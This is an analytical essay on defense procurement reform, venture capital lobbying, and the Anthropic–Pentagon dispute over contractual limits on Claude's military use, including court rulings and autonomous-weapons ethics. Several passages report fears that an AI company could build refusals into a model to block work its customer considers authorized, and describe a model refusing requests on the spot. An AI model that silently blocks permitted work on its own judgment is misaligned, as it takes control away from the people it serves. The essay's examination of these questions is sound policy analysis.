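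The statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, only requires the defense secretary to issue guidance, to supplement existing policy, on when officials should accept commercial use and testing as evidence of past performance. a16z overstates the change when it says that Congress explicitly made such evidence valid. An official who prefers a familiar supplier may still find reasons to choose one.

Much now depends on the Pentagon. Field notes that many of the reforms are policy guidance, and that the new portfolio officials still have to work within existing budgets. Some provisions need new regulations first, which can take two to four years or longer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

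Congress also acted on complaints outside the five. It narrowed the role of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers, moving it away from approving each service's requirements. Field expects this to speed up buying but warns that the services may diverge on weapons they share. The law also strengthens the rules on open interfaces between a weapon's parts, as Smith and Ulevitch wanted in 2023.

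### Why the safeguards exist

Ulevitch says the Pentagon puts compliance "way ahead of capability and speed". But most of the rules that slow it down protect somebody. For example, on many contracts without enough competition, a supplier must disclose its costs so officials can judge whether the price is fair. The new law raises the threshold for that disclosure from $2.5 million to $10 million. This will spare small companies a great deal of paperwork but leave officials with less information about what they are paying for.

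Testing protects the people who work near the machines. In another Navy test, a BlackSea boat accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Smith and Ulevitch accept that safety and security justify thorough testing, and they want automation only if it keeps the same quality standards. Their proposal is sensible for faults that a computer can reproduce, but it would help less when two boats' software fails to communicate in open water.

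Ulevitch also objects to the effort officials put into making sure no losing company can protest an award. Yet he told The Full Ratchet that SpaceX and Palantir, two of the companies that opened this market to startups, both had to sue the government in their early years. They could sue only because the government had to follow rules. If Congress weakens those rules, the next startup may have less protection against an official who favors an incumbent or Anduril.

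### His financial interest

If the Pentagon buys more from these companies, a16z's funds gain, and Ulevitch, as a general partner, can expect to share in the profit. In *Investing Capital to Defend the Nation*, Ulevitch (2025) openly calls investing in American Dynamism "financially rational" as well as patriotic, and he urges pension funds, insurers and endowments to invest in the same fields. Venture capital firms raise their funds from institutions like these. He also writes that investors, "not government", hold the key to defending the country, which is odd because the companies he backs need Congress to promise them years of orders.

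a16z works on the rules as well as the companies. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that it has "a whole team in DC" that explains to members of the House and Senate what startups need. He called this "a rising tide for all companies", and then said that a16z generally tries to give its own companies "an unfair advantage". Boyle wrote an article with Senator Tim Sheehy in support of the reform campaign, and Sheehy and Boyle argued that the private sector, not the government, should drive innovation. Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board in June 2026. The board advises the Pentagon's leaders and does not award contracts, but membership gives him regular access to the people whose decisions affect his firm's investments.

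The missing fifth reform shows how this interest could affect a proposal. A company now loses its nontraditional status if, in the year before a bid, it worked on a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting rules. a16z wants to test instead whether the government reimburses much of the company's research and bidding costs. It says startups can't afford the accounting, which is true of small ones. But investors valued Anduril at $30 billion in June 2025, and a company that size could qualify under the new test if it paid for its own research. According to Field, an earlier Senate proposal would have gone further by automatically treating nontraditional contractors as commercial suppliers. A startup that sold weapons only to the Pentagon could then have used rules meant for goods with an ordinary market.

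In fairness to a16z, prime contractors lobby too, and they profit from the rules that Ulevitch wants to change. If Congress heard only from people with no financial stake in military buying, it would hear from very few who have tried to sell to the Pentagon. Investors who risk their own money on a weapon also have a good reason to find out early whether it works.

An investor's interests can help a reader decide which claims to check, but they don't make those claims false. The calculation about the ten-year contract is the same whether an investor or a critic presents it, and anyone can compare the five reforms with the text of the law. Test results are harder to check because the company usually knows far more than the public. To judge Anduril's description of its crashes as isolated examples, an outsider would need the full number of tests and failures from the military rather than the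 company.

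## Should technology companies limit how the military uses their AI?

Ulevitch thinks technology companies should not limit how the military uses their AI, because he wants elected leaders and the laws they make to determine how the military uses a product. This is a good argument against a company that wants to approve individual operations. It is weaker against Anthropic, which wanted a contract that ruled out two uses of its AI model, Claude.

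### How his argument fits together

Ulevitch's claims about tools and about elected government combine into one argument:

1. People who serve the country deserve the best tools available.
2. It is wrong to hold those tools back from them.
3. Elected leaders, laws and oversight decide how they use the tools.
4. So a supplier should not add limits of its own.

The second step is weaker than it seems. A company that sells the military a product but forbids two uses is still supplying it, and if the product is unreliable for one of those uses, soldiers lose little by not using it that way. So the conclusion depends mainly on the third step. If that step is correct, a supplier's limits are at best unnecessary and at worst let a few executives overrule the voters.

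Ulevitch leaves room for employees who disagree. He told Hoffman that the different policies of Anthropic and OpenAI would be a "sorting algorithm" for staff. An engineer who wants limits can work for a company that sets them. This is fair to the engineer, but it doesn't help citizens who worry about how the military will use the product. It may also leave military suppliers with few employees likely to raise concerns.

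He reasons the same way about Flock Safety, the license-plate camera company. He hosted its chief executive and a sheriff for a16z's *Building Better Communities with Flock Safety*, which sums up the company's approach as "Provide tools, not takes". Flock leaves decisions about local data governance to its customers and gives them tools to manage the data.

Local control has gaps, though. A camera also records drivers from other towns, who can't vote on its use. The Drive's *Flock's CEO Wants Zero Wrongful Stops. I Wasn't the First* points to frequent reports of police officers using Flock's technology to stalk people. Some of those officers went to jail, so the law does work, but only after someone has been harmed. A supplier could make such abuse harder without taking any decision away from voters, for instance by logging every search and flagging unusual ones.

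### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits before it rejected them. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told EconTalk (2026) that the Biden administration agreed to the limits in 2024. The Trump administration kept them when it expanded the contract to as much as $200 million in 2025.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic later sued, and *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes both sides' documents.

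Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". The first reason is a technical judgment that could change as models improve. The second is political and conflicts much more directly with Ulevitch's view that lawmakers should decide.

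In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The two threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

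Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3. The label lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts over risks such as spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Ball says officials typically use it against companies from hostile countries.

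Horowitz rejects this account of the dispute. In The a16z Show's *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (2026), he told Ulevitch that there was no real ethical conflict and that Anthropic "wanted out of the deal". He argued that a supplier already installed on the eve of a war could have gotten any reasonable term it asked for, but that Anthropic stopped returning calls.

The emails make Horowitz's theory hard to believe. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, traded draft contract language from December until March 4, after Hegseth had applied the label. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from the emails that the two sides were fighting over guardrails. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which fits his theory a little better, but a company willing to lose the contract to keep its limits could also have made that offer.

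The Pentagon then made a deal with OpenAI. Ball said in March that the agreement lacked the protections Anthropic had sought. OpenAI planned to rely instead on technical safeguards, training and deploying its model to recognize and refuse requests for domestic mass surveillance.

### Where the dispute stands

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract after announcing the ban, which made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. She also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another AI vendor.

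On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considers authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

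Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

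Hegseth has largely won on contract terms. His January order still makes "any lawful use" the standard, and Google accepted it for classified work in April. But Lin also found that the government was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, so the company's exclusion may not last.

### Refusing, setting terms and keeping a veto

A supplier has three ways to limit the military's use of its AI. It can refuse to sell, as Google did when it let its Project Maven contract lapse. It can sell under a contract that forbids certain uses. Or it can require officers to get its permission for particular operations.

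Ulevitch told Hoffman that he didn't want officials calling him to ask whether they could "hit the enter button", which would give him a veto. Most people would agree with him. An executive in San Francisco knows far less about an operation than the officers running it, and a delay of minutes could kill someone.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits Anthropic asked for were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them through the software nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Nobody had to call Amodei before using it. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

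The Pentagon disputes that last point. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Questioning an operation afterwards doesn't block it, but a commander could reasonably wonder what the company would do next.

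The D.C. Circuit had a better reason for concern, which is that an AI company could in principle build its contractual limits into the next version of its model. Anthropic has no "kill switch" for a model it has already delivered, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old ones forever. However, any AI supplier could add technical limits in an update, including one that accepts all lawful uses.

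OpenAI's plan is closer than Anthropic's to what Ulevitch dislikes. If OpenAI's model can refuse an officer's request on the spot, the company has built something like a veto over individual operations into its product. Anthropic's contract would have let the officer act and left any dispute to the lawyers afterward.

Ulevitch's wider reasoning does apply to contract terms, because a company that bans a whole category of use is also deciding a question that he thinks belongs to elected leaders. But elected governments agreed to these bans twice. The Pentagon makes its own decision when it signs a contract with limits, and it can refuse to sign the next one. It is less free to refuse when there is only one supplier. Ball said Claude was then the only large language model available on classified systems, so the Pentagon could not easily have gone elsewhere in February, though it has more choice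 now.

Someone could accept all of Ulevitch's argument and still oppose the supply chain label, because the argument is about what a supplier ought to do, not whether the government may punish one that disagrees. Wiblin (2026) makes this distinction in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, objecting that Hegseth could have ended the contract but chose a penalty that might destroy the company. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any replacement supplier would face the same threat. Ulevitch told Hoffman that he "can't even personally imagine" putting himself in Amodei's situation, but in his published comments to her he does not say whether the label was justified.

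### Can elected government do the job alone?

Ulevitch trusts laws and oversight to control the military. Surveillance is a hard case for him because the law has fallen behind. Ball gives the example of weather apps that sell their users' locations. The government can buy such data and combine it with web records and satellite images to learn a great deal about one person. In many areas of national security law, none of this counts as surveillance.

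The cost of the work protected most people. If an analyst needs a day to compile one person's file, a thousand analysts working 250 days a year would cover 250,000 people, fewer than one American in a thousand. If software did the same job for a dollar a file, covering all 340 million or so Americans would cost about $340 million, which the Pentagon could easily afford. These figures are invented, but they show how a practice can become mass surveillance without anyone changing the law.

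The phrase "all lawful uses" also does not specify who decides what is lawful. Ball says that in practice the administration decides until a court stops it. He adds that the phrase is unusual in defense contracts, and that a missile contract, for example, does not say the buyer may use the missile for all lawful purposes.

Secrecy makes it harder to object. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept had to sue to get. Horowitz was too optimistic when he told Ulevitch that secrecy is not a problem, because if the Pentagon broke its own rules there would be "a 100% chance" of an immediate leak. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden revealed the secret court orders behind the program in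 2013, and a federal appeals court later held that Congress had never authorized it.

Executives are still not a good substitute for Congress. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and a company can change its policy whenever its leaders or investors want. Ulevitch would probably agree with the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

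A limit could also endanger soldiers in a war. A swarm of drones could attack a base faster than any operator could approve shots. If the only software able to respond came with a ban on autonomous weapons that covered defensive fire, the base commander would have to break the contract or accept the losses. Careful drafters could exempt defensive fire, but they could not foresee every case.

So the weakness in Ulevitch's premise supports better laws more than it supports powerful suppliers. Congress could restrict the purchase of location data at any time. Until it does, a contractual limit offers some protection, but the government can reject the limit and a rival supplier can offer its AI without one. Ulevitch has not said publicly what a company should do when it believes the law has a gap.

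### The objections to autonomous weapons

Anthropic's other limit raises the separate question of whether anyone should build autonomous weapons at all. Critics worry first about mistakes. People make them too, but a thousand soldiers will not all misread a scene in the same way. A fault in a drone's software is present in every copy until someone fixes it.

It is also unclear who would be responsible if a drone selected and killed a family by mistake. The commander would not have chosen them, the programmer would never have seen them, and the manufacturer might have met every requirement in its contract. Criminal liability usually requires that someone intended the harm or recklessly ignored the danger. This matters for Ulevitch in particular, because elected leaders can control the use of force only if someone below them can be held responsible for it.

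Finally, leaders may go to war more readily if their own soldiers stay at home. Three of Ulevitch's colleagues respond to this objection in *No Man Left Behind* (Penny, Oliver and Chen, 2026). They say that nobody accuses Kevlar or medevac helicopters of encouraging war, and that it would be wrong to leave soldiers in danger merely to restrain politicians. They argue that a democracy breaks its promise to the people who serve if it sends a 19-year-old when it could send a machine.

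The moral point is serious, but it is based on only one side's deaths. Suppose that over 20 years a country would fight either one war with crewed forces, losing 5,000 soldiers, or three wars with machines, losing 200 soldiers in each. Using machines would cut its own deaths from 5,000 to 600. But if each war also killed 20,000 other people, total deaths would rise from 25,000 to 60,600. Whether machines would really lead to more wars is uncertain, but the comparison with Kevlar doesn't settle the question. Penny and colleagues also imagine refighting Iwo Jima with drones and almost no American casualties, but they do not say how many of the 21,000 Japanese defenders would survive.

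Some critics fear that machines remove a soldier's natural reluctance to kill. Penny and his co-authors respond that this reluctance never restrained the leaders who order wars. That is true, but soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order to shoot civilians, and a machine will do so only if someone has designed it to.

Other critics fear that a country that leads in autonomy will attack before its rivals catch up. The three authors point out that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them again after bombing Japan. Yet they also write that nuclear weapons keep the peace because the consequences of using them are too severe, while drones are appealing because they are cheap. They even cite recent American operations against Iran and Venezuela as demonstrations of what autonomy can do.

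Their essay says little about error or responsibility. It asserts that an AI targeting system "cannot make the same error" as the commanders who overestimated the damage from the bombardment in 1945, but it offers no test results, even though Ukrainian operators found that target-locking software often failed. The essay is more convincing when it points out that the same navigation technology can carry wounded soldiers out of places where a human driver would die, though Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare would not have prevented that use.

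Ulevitch has answered few of these objections. He predicted to Axios that rules will hold back robot soldiers, but did not say what those rules should be. Speaking about war in general in a16z's group conversation, he said "we can fight over there or we can fight here", and that he would rather fight over there. That assumes the fight is coming anyway, so it does not address the worry that cheap machines will make leaders go to war more often. He has not said publicly who should be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person.

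### The rules on human judgment

American policy permits autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each attack, so a commander might exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

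The military said that humans made the final decisions when it used AI tools in the war with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The military was describing its practice, and the directive would have allowed less human control.

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, though countries have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, but its resolutions are not binding.

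The general law of war forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, including attacks with autonomous weapons. Beyond that, the main American limits on these weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses of its AI in such weapons is therefore relying mostly on the Pentagon to restrain itself.
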